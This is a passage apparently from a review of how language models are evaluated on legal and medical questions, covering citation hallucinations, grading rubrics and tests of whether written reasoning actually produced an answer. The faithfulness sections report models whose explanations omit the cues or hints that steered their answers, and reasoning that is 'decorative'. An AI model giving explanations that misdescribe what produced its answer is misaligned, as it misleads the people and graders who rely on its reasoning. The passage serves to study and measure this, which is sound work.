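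A model judge checked the full record of each agent's work for 27 kinds of error. Nineteen are errors of law, such as misstating an element, getting a deadline wrong or citing a statute that does not exist. The other eight are faults in the agent's procedure, such as misreading a search result or contradicting an earlier step. On questions with a definite answer, an average of 68% of correct answers came with at least one error of law, and 37% with at least one procedural fault.

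The share with an error of law varied little, from 61% for one of the GPT-5.4 agents to 78% for one built on a small Qwen model, while the share with a procedural fault ranged from 7% to 85%. Better tools and planning may therefore reduce an agent's procedural faults without much reducing its errors of law.

The design of the test pushes up the 68% wrong-reason rate. Zhou and colleagues kept a question with a definite answer only if six other models had each failed it all four times they tried. Lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of the right answers on questions this hard. The list of errors also includes omissions, such as leaving out an exception that decides the case, so some answers counted as flawed may have been incomplete without containing anything false.

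As with the Spanish examination, more checks per answer push the rate up. The judge agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of 1,395 decisions, which leaves room for false alarms. Suppose that it wrongly reported an error in 5% of its checks, that all 19 errors of law could apply to an answer, and that the false alarms were independent. Then

chance of flagging a flawless answer = 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

The true figure is probably lower, because false alarms tend to cluster and not every check applies to every question. But a judge can be right about most individual errors and still greatly overstate the number of flawed answers.

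### Kinds of citation fault

The 68% figure includes both citation faults and other errors of law. Readers need different knowledge to find each kind of citation fault, as the table shows. The first three examples come from Zhou and colleagues.

| Fault | Example | What a reader must do to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Citing Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles | Look for the source |
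| Misgrounded citation: a real source that does not support the claim | Citing Article 1062 of the Code for the joint debts of a married couple, when it deals with their joint property | Read the source |
| Source of the wrong rank or jurisdiction | Relying on a local regulation to override a statute that ranks above it | Know which sources bind the court |
| Rule stated too broadly | Citing the ordinary deadline for an appeal when an exception applies | Read the exceptions and compare them with the facts |

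The last fault is the easiest to miss because the source is real, concerns the right subject and contains the words that the model attributes to it. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) illustrates it with Rule 4(a)(1) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. Part A gives a party 30 days to appeal in an ordinary federal civil case, and Part B extends this to 60 days if the United States or one of its agencies is a party.

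In one example, a person loses a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, a federal agency, and the court enters judgment on 1 May 2026. The person asks whether the deadline is 30 days. A model that says yes and cites part A is wrong, because the deadline is 30 June, 60 days after the judgment. The same answer and citation would have been correct if the opponent had been a private company.

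If the example changes slightly, the wrong rule gives the right conclusion. Suppose the person filed the appeal on 20 May and asks whether it was in time. An answer key would mark "Yes, because part A allows 30 days" as correct. But someone in the same position who had not filed by 10 June and relied on that reason would give up the appeal with almost three weeks left to file.

### Hallucination as a failure of warrant

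Taranukhin and Shwartz use the deadline example to argue that invented cases are only the simplest form of legal hallucination. They propose that researchers should ask whether authority warrants each consequential claim, meaning each claim that could change what the user does. A source warrants a claim if it meets five conditions:

- it exists;
- it supports the claim;
- it applies in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances;
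- it is current on the relevant date;
- it has the legal status that the model gives it.

Common tests cover fewer of these conditions. The 30-day answer would pass a test of whether the source exists. It would also pass a test of relevance, because part A concerns deadlines for civil appeals, and at least partly pass a comparison of the sentence with the source, because part A does set a 30-day deadline. The fault appears only when someone checks the rule against the facts and sees that the opponent is a federal agency.

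A legal argument can be warranted even if it loses. A lawyer may ask a court to change the law if she states the current law accurately, presents the change as an argument and discloses contrary authority.

Taranukhin and Shwartz predict that tests of warrant will reveal serious failures that tests of accuracy, existence and relevance can miss. So far they have run only a small pilot, for which they chose six questions and wrote three answers to each by hand: one that applied a default rule, one that refused to help, and one that limited its claims to what the authority supported. None of the answers came from real models. All 18 passed on existence and relevance, but five failed on warrant.

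The published labels only weakly support the prediction. In at least three of the five failures, the conclusion is wrong. One gives the 30-day deadline, one explains why Justice Ginsburg dissented from a decision she had in fact joined, and one applies an abortion standard the Supreme Court has overruled. An ordinary answer key would have caught all three. Taranukhin and Shwartz also recorded, at the sentence level, how well a source supported each answer, and a check that counted partial support as a failure would have picked out exactly the same five answers.

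The pilot gives stronger support to a separate part of the proposal, which grades whether the model was right to answer, ask for more facts, warn the user or refuse. The six refusals passed on warrant because they contained no unsupported claims, but they failed this separate test because they withheld information the user could safely have had.

The prediction needs testing on answers with correct conclusions, such as the one about the appeal filed on 20 May. As a next step, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose using 20 to 50 questions and answers from several public systems. They accept that their case would be weaker if checking for warrant rarely changed an evaluation's result.

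They also respond to the objection that the law is too contested for such labels. Their scheme includes an "unsettled" label, and a model earns credit for reporting a real disagreement and loses it for presenting one side as settled law. The objection about cost is harder to answer, since they estimate that a set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and more if the questions were hard. They reply that cheaper tests cost less because they hide the risk. This is persuasive for deadlines and rights to benefits, where a mistake can be irreversible, but less so for background explanations, where they would accept lighter checks themselves.

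### How often models cite badly

Companies that sell legal research tools have tried to prevent bad citations by making the model retrieve real documents before it answers. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested three such products, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. They counted both incorrect answers and answers whose cited sources did not support them as hallucinations, so the range does not show how many correct answers had bad citations. The tests date from 2024, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

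Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, cite those rates as a reason for people to verify the tools' output. They had three models take the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge. But all three failed the written judgment, where weaknesses included incorrect citations of legal provisions.

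#### Citations in Japanese bar exam essays

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) examines 189 answers to 21 essay questions, written by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, all released in 2024 or 2025. A law school graduate checked every mention of a law or precedent. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number did not match a real source, or if the model's quotation contradicted the original.

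When o3 received only the question, it hallucinated 34.7% of its mentions (236 of 681), compared with 22.8% (126 of 552) when it also received sample answers to other questions and the text of relevant statutes. Across all models and settings, 66.9% of 441 mentions of precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of 2,575 mentions of laws.

A model can make fewer false citations by citing less. Given only the question, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 11.7%, but it made only 103 mentions in 21 essays, or about five per essay, compared with about 32 per essay for o3. Legal academics still preferred o3's essays, which averaged 29.8 points out of 100, to GPT-4o's, which averaged 16.2. An essay can evidently earn more marks than another while citing many more false sources. High marks and a low hallucination rate can also occur together. When given examples and statutes, Claude 3 Opus had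 both the highest average mark (37.1) and the lowest hallucination rate (5.1%), though that rate still amounts to 18 false mentions in 21 essays, or nearly one per essay.

Choi and colleagues do not report citation faults separately for the better answers. The academics rated only 27 of the 189 essays adequate or good, and none excellent. The citation check also did not test whether a source supported the model's argument. If a model correctly named a real statute but applied it to facts the statute did not cover, the mention counted as accurate. One person made all the accuracy judgments, so agreement between checkers could not be measured.

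#### Whether models can spot a misgrounded citation

Another model could in principle check citations before anyone relies on them. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this with the short notes that lawyers often add after a citation to say what the case decided. They used a language model to write 849 accurate notes on 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, and then to produce altered versions that the decision either contradicted or did not address. Seven models read the full decision for each of the resulting 3,396 notes and judged whether it supported the note.

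On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the notes that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those that it did not address. The rate for the unaddressed notes ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz had used it to collect the real notes that served as examples for the artificial ones.

Among the unaddressed notes, the models had the most difficulty with those that mentioned a plausible precedent the decision never cited, and they judged 72% of these correctly. Among the contradicted notes, they had the most difficulty with those that attributed the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge or a dissenting view to the majority, and they judged 86% correctly. Confusing the two is a serious mistake about authority because a dissent is not binding.

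If a brief cited four decisions that do not address the point, and errors were independent, a model with the average error rate would accept at least one of the citations about half the time. Gemini would do so about 14% of the time.

The benchmark measures how well models detect such faults in artificial notes, not how often models produce them or how often those faults accompany a correct legal conclusion.

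It also includes a disputable example. One note describes a case as an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The decision gives only the number of the section of New York's traffic law that the defendant violated. That section does cover leaving the scene of such an accident, so the note is true, but Demir and Canbaz label it unsupported because the decision doesn't state what the section covers. Models frequently accepted the note, which Demir and Canbaz take as a sign that the models' general legal knowledge overrides the text they are given.

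Many lawyers would accept the note too, because they could confirm it by looking up the section. It would probably also qualify as supported under Taranukhin and Shwartz's scheme, which has a label for inferential support that applies when a source supports a claim through a definition or another rule it refers to. A wrong-reason rate that counts citation faults therefore depends on which inferences from a cited source the grader allowed.

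### A court order that relied on cases that do not exist

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed cases and quotations invented by ChatGPT. A federal court in New York discovered the problem before relying on them and sanctioned the lawyers. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge in Georgia signed an order without noticing that two of the cases it relied on do not exist.

A husband had obtained a divorce after notifying his wife only by publishing a notice. She later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that this form of notice was improper. The judge refused, in an order that cited two fake cases and that the husband's lawyer appeared to have written. When the wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, the lawyer filed a brief citing more cases that did not exist or were irrelevant.

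The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order and sent the case back for a new hearing on the wife's request. It also imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer. The court suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI, but it made no finding about how the false cases got into the order.

The court did not decide that the wife should have won. The trial judge's refusal may have been the right outcome, if the husband was entitled to give notice by publication. That could depend on facts such as how hard he had tried to find her, and an appeal court does not normally make findings that belong to the trial judge, a limit the Supreme Court also recognised in *Chenery*. The wife therefore got a new hearing without first having to show that the refusal was wrong.

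## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The trial judge in *Shahid v. Esaam* signed an order citing two nonexistent cases. The cases may have persuaded the judge, or the judge may have already decided to refuse the wife's request and would have signed without them. Nobody can tell which by reading the order. Similarly, a reader can't tell from a language model's answer whether the written reasoning produced the conclusion, even when that reasoning is sound.

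### Why the text alone cannot settle the question

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each from all the text before it. When it states a diagnosis, that text includes both the patient's details and the model's written reasoning. It can therefore get the diagnosis directly from the patient's details, whatever the reasoning contains, for instance because its training data included a similar question. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) similarly points out that when a model fills in a structured outline before answering, the outline can be plausible and agree with the answer even if the answer came from a shortcut in the question.

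Experiments have shown that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing cues to prompts. The cues steered the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. Reasoning models do better but still omit a great deal. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Someone who read only the explanations that omitted a cue or hint would have seen an ordinary argument for the answer.

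### Editing the reasoning and editing the question

To find out what produced an answer, researchers change something and see what else changes. The case of the man with the aortic dissection can illustrate the two main ways of doing this.

To test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, a researcher can let the model answer normally, then change one step of the reasoning, for example from "his first ECG was normal" to "his first ECG shows a heart attack". She deletes everything after that step and has the model continue from there, with the question unchanged. If the model still answers "aortic dissection", the step probably had little effect on the answer. If the answer changes, the model was using the written reasoning.

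She can also change a finding in the case, for example by making the man's blood pressure equal in both arms, and have the model start again. Then she checks whether the new reasoning reflects the change and whether the answer is different. If the answer changes but the reasoning doesn't reflect the edit, something missing from the reasoning must have affected the answer.

Editing the question and editing the reasoning test different things, so reasoning can pass one test and fail the other. The first tests whether the reasoning depends on the facts of the case, and the second tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

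*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early form of the test, which cut the reasoning short or removed steps from it. Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied this to medicine by deleting one step at a time from the reasoning of three closed models on multiple-choice questions. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and the changes improved answers about as often as they made them worse, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026). The models may still have relied on some of the other 90%, because if two steps make the same point, deleting either one may not change the answer.

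Whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning also varies with how hard the question is. Jia and Mu took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, planted an error in one step and made the model continue. It followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials on school arithmetic, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. The errors planted in the arithmetic were of a different kind, but the other two tests used the same five kinds of error. A model may therefore ignore its written reasoning on an easy exam question but depend on it in a difficult case.

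### An audit of reasoning on medical questions

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, used both methods in a large audit published in August 2026. They tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. They made 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the reasoning and 13 to the question, and collected about 364,000 answers. (Some 54,000 of these were to non-medical questions, which the team used for comparison.)

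Their main measure uses three families of edit to the question. One changes the patient's age or sex, another negates a phrase (so that "reports" becomes "does not report"), and the third reverses a word for severity, such as "mild" or "acute". After each edit, the team checked whether the model's new reasoning mentioned the change and whether its answer was different. The chain-decoupling rate, named after "chain of thought", a common term for step-by-step reasoning, is the share of edits that had neither effect:

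chain-decoupling rate = edits not mentioned in the reasoning and followed by the same answer / all scored edits

Xu and colleagues could calculate this for the 11 open models, with 965 edits each. The results for all 10,615 edits were as follows.

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

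The chain-decoupling rate was therefore 72.9%. In one example, the team asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that people can get soon after climbing to high altitude. The model correctly chose acetazolamide. They then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years produce too many red blood cells. In its new reasoning, the model wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed treatment for the acute disease, and chose acetazolamide again.

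The rate was between 68% and 96% for nine of the 11 models. Two medical models at the top of that range, BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B, wrote only about 21 words of reasoning, which left little room to mention anything. Without them, the overall rate was 68.5%. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 25.6%, but this does not show that it read the questions carefully, because it answered only 24% of the original questions correctly and more than half of the edits changed its answer without appearing in its reasoning.

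#### When the same answer is still right

A model is often right to keep its answer after an edit. Doctors also use acetazolamide for chronic mountain sickness, so it remains the best of the four options in the example. Xu and colleagues asked two clinicians to review 197 edited questions. For 98.5% of the questions, neither clinician thought the edit had clearly changed the right answer.

This figure overstates the agreement, because it includes questions that one or both clinicians found ambiguous. They agreed on only 60.4% of the questions that the answer had definitely not changed. In about a quarter of the sample, the team had also only added an irrelevant fact. One clinician rated 27% of the edited questions invalid and another 37% borderline. The editing rules could change a 40-year-old into a five-year-old regardless of the rest of the case.

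Most of the answers did not need to change, so the criticism of the models is that their reasoning did not mention the edited detail. How serious that omission is depends on the edit. Llama's reasoning about mountain sickness was clearly flawed, because it discussed a disease that the question no longer asked about. But a good doctor explaining why a patient needs a particular antibiotic might not mention the patient's age, whether it is 72 or 55. Roughly 60% of the scored edits changed only age or sex, based on the published figures for how often each kind of edit could be applied. It would be useful to compare how often the models mentioned those details before and after the edit.

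A model could also take an edit into account without repeating the new word. To check for this, Xu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the reasoning used the edit in substance, and the overall rate changed only slightly, to 74.3%. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, was one of the models under test, but its labels agreed fairly well with one researcher's (a kappa of 0.75).

A high chain-decoupling rate can also occur when the reasoning did produce the answer. Llama may have misread the question, reasoned about the acute disease and chosen the drug because of that reasoning. The 16.6% of edits that changed the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning are better evidence of unfaithfulness, because they show an influence on the answer that the reader could not see. However, a small change of wording can also change the answer when a model is almost evenly split between two options.

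#### Editing or removing the reasoning

Xu and colleagues used two further tests to check whether the models' written reasoning produced their answers. They shortened the reasoning, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted an irrelevant remark, then had the models continue. For 11 of the 14 models, these edits changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points on average.

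However, accuracy can stay stable even when many individual answers change. Mistral-7B changed its answer in 30% of cases when the team cut its reasoning short, yet its average accuracy after the edits was slightly higher than before. The edits were also mild, since none was designed to insert a false medical reason, and one of the irrelevant remarks was a reminder about the order of operations in arithmetic.

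In the other test, the nine ordinary open models answered without written reasoning. The median model was 0.4 points more accurate this way. The models therefore generally did not need to write out their reasoning to reach their answers on these exam questions, much as two models did equally well on the Spanish residency examination without its images. This result is stronger evidence than the chain-decoupling rate, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect when it was present. Llama-3.1-8B was 12 points less accurate with written reasoning, so the reasoning, or the instruction to produce it, evidently affected its answers.

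Xu and colleagues call written reasoning "decorative" when it did not produce the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what produced the answer, and they accept that decorative reasoning can still help a reader check an answer.

Despite its title, the audit does not measure how often right answers had decorative reasoning. Every model received the same 965 scored edits whether or not it had answered the original question correctly, and many of the questions, like the one about mountain sickness, did not ask for a diagnosis. The open models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024. The three closed models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, have all been superseded. The team had stored only these models' answers to the edited questions, so it could not examine their reasoning.

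When the team rearranged the answer options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on three of the benchmarks fell from 77% to 39%. If others can reproduce a drop this large, many of the model's right answers must have depended partly on the position of the correct option.

### Planting a flawed legal argument

In *RFEval* (February 2026), Han, Lee and Do went further than deleting or rearranging steps and gave models a complete but flawed argument for a wrong answer. Their benchmark has 7,186 questions in seven areas, including 1,082 multiple-choice questions on professional law. For each question, OpenAI's o3 wrote an argument with a subtle error that led to a particular wrong option. GPT-5 then removed arguments that were obviously wrong or did not point to a single option.

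Each of 12 open reasoning models first answered the question normally. Then the team placed the flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning trace, as if the model had written it, and had the model continue. A model judge identified which option each part of the output supported. The team left out questions on which the model's own reasoning agreed with the planted argument. These were about a quarter of the legal questions.

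Han and colleagues count a model as faithful on a question if it meets three conditions, each scored 1 or 0:

faithful = consistent before × consistent after × influenced

An output is consistent if its reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same option, or if the model points out an error when it switches options. The model must be consistent both in its normal answer and after the planted argument. The argument influenced the model if the model's own reasoning or its answer then supports a different option than before.

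Suppose the person appealing against the Department of Veterans Affairs files on day 45. The model correctly reasons that the appeal is on time because the limit is 60 days when the opponent is a federal agency. The researchers then plant an argument that the appeal is late because the limit in federal civil cases is 30 days. The model might continue in one of three ways.

| How the model continues | Consistent after | Influenced | Faithful |
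|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the 30-day limit and answers "late" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applies the 60-day limit without explaining the switch and answers "in time" | No | No | No |
| Points out that the opponent is a federal agency and answers "in time" | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows a weakness in the measure. The model catches the error, explains it and gives the right answer, which is what a lawyer would want. The published formula still counts this as a failure because neither the model's reasoning nor its answer differs from the original.

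The models' written reasoning was faithful 70.2% of the time on legal questions, compared with 50.3% across all seven areas and 28.1% in mathematics. The legal rate ranged from 39.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 91.0% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The rate was 51.7% on the task closest to medicine, answering questions about the abstracts of biomedical papers.

Han and colleagues suggest that legal questions allow several defensible lines of argument, so a model can continue from a planted one without contradicting itself. Where the planted argument had any influence on a legal question, it changed both the model's reasoning and its answer 87.5% of the time. The high legal figure may therefore mean that models are easy to mislead with a bad legal argument. Inconsistency after the planted argument accounted for 58% of the failures, and in most of those the model dropped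 the argument without saying what was wrong with it.

After allowing for differences between models and between tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness, which could easily be due to chance.

Neither accuracy nor this measure shows whether a model used the authority it cited. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) proposes a more direct test for law, which changes the cited authority and checks whether the model's decision depends on it. A model that cites a contract clause but gives the same answer when the clause is altered may not have relied on it.

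### The difficulty of testing current models

Developers of closed models usually prevent outsiders from editing a reasoning trace. Han and colleagues tried to get around this with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both now have successors. Using only mathematics questions, they presented the flawed argument as an earlier turn in a conversation and asked the model to continue. Claude met their standard of faithfulness on 86.7% of the questions and GPT-5.1 on 13.3%. The gap may have little to do with faithfulness, because GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's and criticised it, which is a sensible response to someone else's error. Han and colleagues therefore kept these results out of their main comparison.

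*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, which requires access to a model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model either. The researchers looked for concepts that were active both when the model reasoned in writing and when it answered directly, then suppressed those concepts and measured how much less likely the answer became. They conclude that a resemblance between the written reasoning and the model's internal concepts isn't enough to establish faithfulness, and that researchers need to test whether the concepts drive the answer.

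### What this means for grading

A model that accepts the planted 30-day limit is faithful on Han and colleagues' measure, but its reasoning is unsound. The model that took its dissection diagnosis from the user's colleague gave sound reasoning that was unfaithful, so a grade for one property cannot replace a grade for the other. Jiang and colleagues recommend testing faithfulness in a separate experiment alongside the rubric, because a checklist cannot verify why a model wrote what it did. They add that even a changed answer does not prove that the original explanation was faithful. A model that follows a planted argument may still have ignored its own.

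A doctor can recognise MedGemma's claim about pulmonary fibrosis and clubbing as false, and a grader can count it towards the wrong-reason rate, without knowing whether it affected the diagnosis of lung cancer. But a hospital that wants to know whether MedGemma will miss fibrosis in other patients needs to find out whether the claim affects the model's diagnoses. It could test this by changing the case so that the clubbing had developed over several years and checking, from the conclusions alone, whether the model still rules fibrosis out.

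## What rubric items about the conclusion can and cannot detect

The hospital in that example can learn about MedGemma's reasoning from its conclusions because it compares two versions of a case. Most tests use only one version, and a grader marks each answer against a rubric. The rubric's items determine how much a false reason can affect the score.

### From item marks to a score

In a typical rubric, items that describe something a good answer should contain have positive points, and items that describe an error have negative points. The score is

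score = (points for positive items met − penalty points for errors found) / total of all positive points

An answer that meets every positive item and contains none of the listed errors scores 100%. An answer with enough of these errors can score below zero.

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, uses this formula with 48,562 items. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) adopted it for 500 legal and 600 financial questions. Lawyers wrote 10 to 30 items for each legal question and gave each a value from −10 to 10. A model judge marks the items one at a time, and the tested model's overall result is its average score across the questions.

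### Why conclusion items give the same score to sound and unsound reasoning

A conclusion item is one that a grader can mark by looking only at what the answer concludes or recommends. If a rubric contains only conclusion items, it gives the grader no way to distinguish two answers that reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

1. The mark for each item depends only on the conclusion.
2. The two answers have the same conclusion, so they get the same mark on every item.
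3. The rubric sets the points for each item in advance, so the two answers earn the same points and lose the same penalties.
4. The total of positive points also comes from the rubric, so the two scores are equal.

Adding more conclusion items or changing their point values would not give different scores to two answers with the same conclusions, and neither would a rule that gives zero to any dangerous recommendation. A rubric can look thorough, with separate items for the diagnosis, the next test, the drug and the dose, and still give full marks to an answer whose reasons are all false.

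In a mixed rubric, the reasons can affect only the points attached to reasoning items, which a grader can mark only by examining the reasons. Let C be the positive points for conclusion items, R the positive points for reasoning items, and P the total penalties for bad reasoning. For two answers with the same conclusion,

largest possible difference in score = (R + P) / (C + R)

If a rubric assigns 90 of its 100 positive points to the conclusion and has no penalties for bad reasoning, the reasoning can change the score by at most 10 percentage points.

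The proof assumes that the grader marks each item as written. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested a looser method, in which a model judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Such a judge can take off marks for a false reason that no item mentions. But it can also overlook the reason, or excuse it because the diagnosis is right, and the rating doesn't show which happened.

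### A worked example

A 45-year-old woman suddenly becomes breathless ten days after a knee operation. She has a sharp pain when she breathes in and a swollen calf, but no fever or cough, and her chest X-ray is clear. She has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has lodged in the arteries of the lungs. A rubric for this case has three conclusion items:

- diagnoses pulmonary embolism (10 points);
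- recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries (8 points);
- recommends starting a drug that stops clots from growing (7 points).

Two answers do all three, and both score 25/25. One adds that pneumonia is less likely because she has no fever or cough and her X-ray is clear. The other rules out pneumonia by claiming that it doesn't cause pain on breathing in. That is false, because pneumonia often causes this pain by inflaming the lining of the lungs.

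The author of the rubric could try to catch the false reason by adding items.

| Rubric | Sound answer | Unsound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion items only | 25/25 (100%) | 25/25 (100%) |
| Adds 5 points for "explains why pneumonia is less likely" | 30/30 (100%) | 30/30 (100%) |
| Requires the explanation to be valid | 30/30 (100%) | 25/30 (83%) |
| Also takes off 5 points for "states that pneumonia does not cause pain on breathing in" | 30/30 (100%) | 20/30 (67%) |

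The first addition has no effect because a false explanation also satisfies it. Requiring a valid explanation lowers the unsound answer's score to 83%, but an answer that never mentions pneumonia would get the same score, so the score doesn't distinguish a false reason from a missing one.

The penalty makes that distinction only if the rubric's author foresaw this particular error. If the model had instead ruled out pneumonia because the woman is under 65, which is equally wrong, its score would have stayed at 83%.

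A model can also give a valid reason and a false one together. An answer that mentions the clear X-ray and then adds the false claim about pain scores 30/30 until the author adds the penalty, because positive items add points for good reasons but don't subtract any for bad ones.

These differences shrink further in an average. Suppose a model reaches the right conclusion for every such patient but gives only a false reason for excluding pneumonia in 30% of its answers. Its wrong-reason rate is 30%, yet under the rubric that requires a valid explanation it averages 95%:

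average score = 0.7 × 30/30 + 0.3 × 25/30 = 95%

#### The difficulty with the word "valid"

An item that requires a valid explanation can only be marked by a grader who knows enough medicine to judge validity. Rubric authors usually try to avoid this. Akyürek and colleagues required each item to contain all the information needed to mark it, and Gunjal and colleagues wanted items that a judge could mark without specialist knowledge.

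To follow these rules, the author would have to write out the acceptable reason, for example "explains that pneumonia is less likely because there is no fever and the X-ray is clear". A grader without medical training can grade this item, but an answer that gives a different good reason gets no credit. The author can reduce the problem by listing several acceptable reasons, if she can think of them.

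### Reasoning items in published rubrics

The share of a rubric's points that goes to reasoning items would show how exposed the rubric is to this problem. The published categories of real rubrics don't give that share, because they sort items by topic or importance. HealthBench, for example, divides its items among accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following, and accuracy can include both items about a conclusion and items about the reasons for it.

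Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, basing them on reference answers. They sorted the rubric items into categories by importance, and one of their two scoring methods gave each category a fixed weight.

| Category | Weight | Share of medical items |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important | 0.7 | 34.1% |
| Optional | 0.3 | 22.1% |
| Pitfall (an error to avoid) | 0.9 | 13.1% |

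An essential rubric item can concern either the conclusion or the reasoning. One published question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours to correct a dangerous excess of acid in his blood. The essential items include the recommended dose, about 150 milliequivalents, and the use of the right formula. The formula gives 780 milliequivalents, and a further item, marked important, is an explanation of why doctors give only part of that at first. A model that guessed 150 and explained nothing would score low on this rubric.

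#### Legal rubrics

PRBench's "Process Transparency & Auditability" category covers whether an answer shows enough of its working for another professional to check, but it applies only to the finance questions. The nearest legal category, "Application of Law to the Facts", includes both items about the conclusion and items about the reasoning.

In one published legal question, a man in New Hampshire used his phone to record a police officer who had searched his house without a warrant, and prosecutors charged him with illegal wiretapping. His lawyer asks for the best defence. Two of the rubric items under "Application of Law to the Facts" are worth 8 points each. One is for stating the conclusion that the charge "will likely be dismissed". The other is for recommending dismissal because the charge violates the free-speech protections of the state's constitution, so a grader has to read the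 answer's reason to mark it.

Most of the other items in that rubric name a rule, a precedent or an argument, so an answer with the right prediction but bad reasons would lose many points. Akyürek and colleagues write that models often reach correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, but they don't report how many answers did this.

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, divides 12,337 rubric items for 649 legal questions into six categories. The largest category, "Reasoning and Logic", contains 4,151 items, or 34%.

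The published examples suggest that this is not a clean count of reasoning items. In one, a man called Zeng repeatedly sent money to someone he had feelings for and then sued to get it back as a loan. The recipient asks how likely Zeng is to win. Three of the published items for this question come under "Reasoning and Logic":

- 6 points for concluding that Zeng's chance of success is fairly low;
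- a penalty of 8 points for treating the money as an agreed loan without questioning that description;
- a penalty of 6 points for advising the recipient to admit that it was a loan.

Only the penalty for failing to question the loan requires the grader to examine the reasoning. The other two items concern a conclusion and a recommendation. Other categories also contain reasoning items, such as one under "Legal Accuracy" that requires the answer to explain that transfer records alone do not prove a loan. The true number of reasoning items could therefore be higher or lower than 4,151.

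A high score for reasoning and logic doesn't establish that a model's reasoning is sound. Sound reasoning needs true premises, so a model that argues coherently from a misstated rule may score well for reasoning but badly for legal accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 64% for reasoning and logic but 38% for legal accuracy, and 16 of the 18 models scored higher for reasoning than for accuracy.

An answer can score low even when its reasoning is sound. In another published example, three creditors have claims over the same car, and a model must decide who gets paid first. The model correctly explained that a repairer who keeps a car until its owner pays the bill ranks ahead of a lender with a mortgage on it. But it earned nothing on an item that also required it to cite Article 456 of China's Civil Code, because Chen and colleagues instructed the judge to reject an item unless the answer meets every part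 of it. The model's reasoning was sound, but it lost the points for omitting a citation that a court might well want.

### Penalties for errors the author foresaw

Published rubrics already contain penalties like the one for the false claim about pneumonia. The New Hampshire rubric deducts points if the answer mentions *State v. Gerring*. A lawyer had to think of that case in advance, so an answer that relied on some other unsuitable precedent would not lose those points.

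Gunjal and colleagues found that leaving out pitfall items made no difference to the performance of a model they trained. They suggest this is because pitfall items are hard to write, since the writer has to anticipate a model's most common or most serious errors, which often takes human intuition and expertise. The one pitfall item in the bicarbonate example concerns failing to mention the risk of correcting the acid too quickly, so some of the 13% of items in this category target omissions rather than false statements.

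*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 92 questions about lung cancer, is the most direct attempt to penalise wrong reasons behind right conclusions. An automated system wrote its 1,691 rubric items from a clinical guideline and the research behind it. The penalty items cover three levels of harm. The mildest, a "near miss", is a factual or reasoning error that does not change the final recommendation. The next is recommending an inferior treatment, and the worst is recommending a dangerous one, which reduces the score for the whole question to zero.

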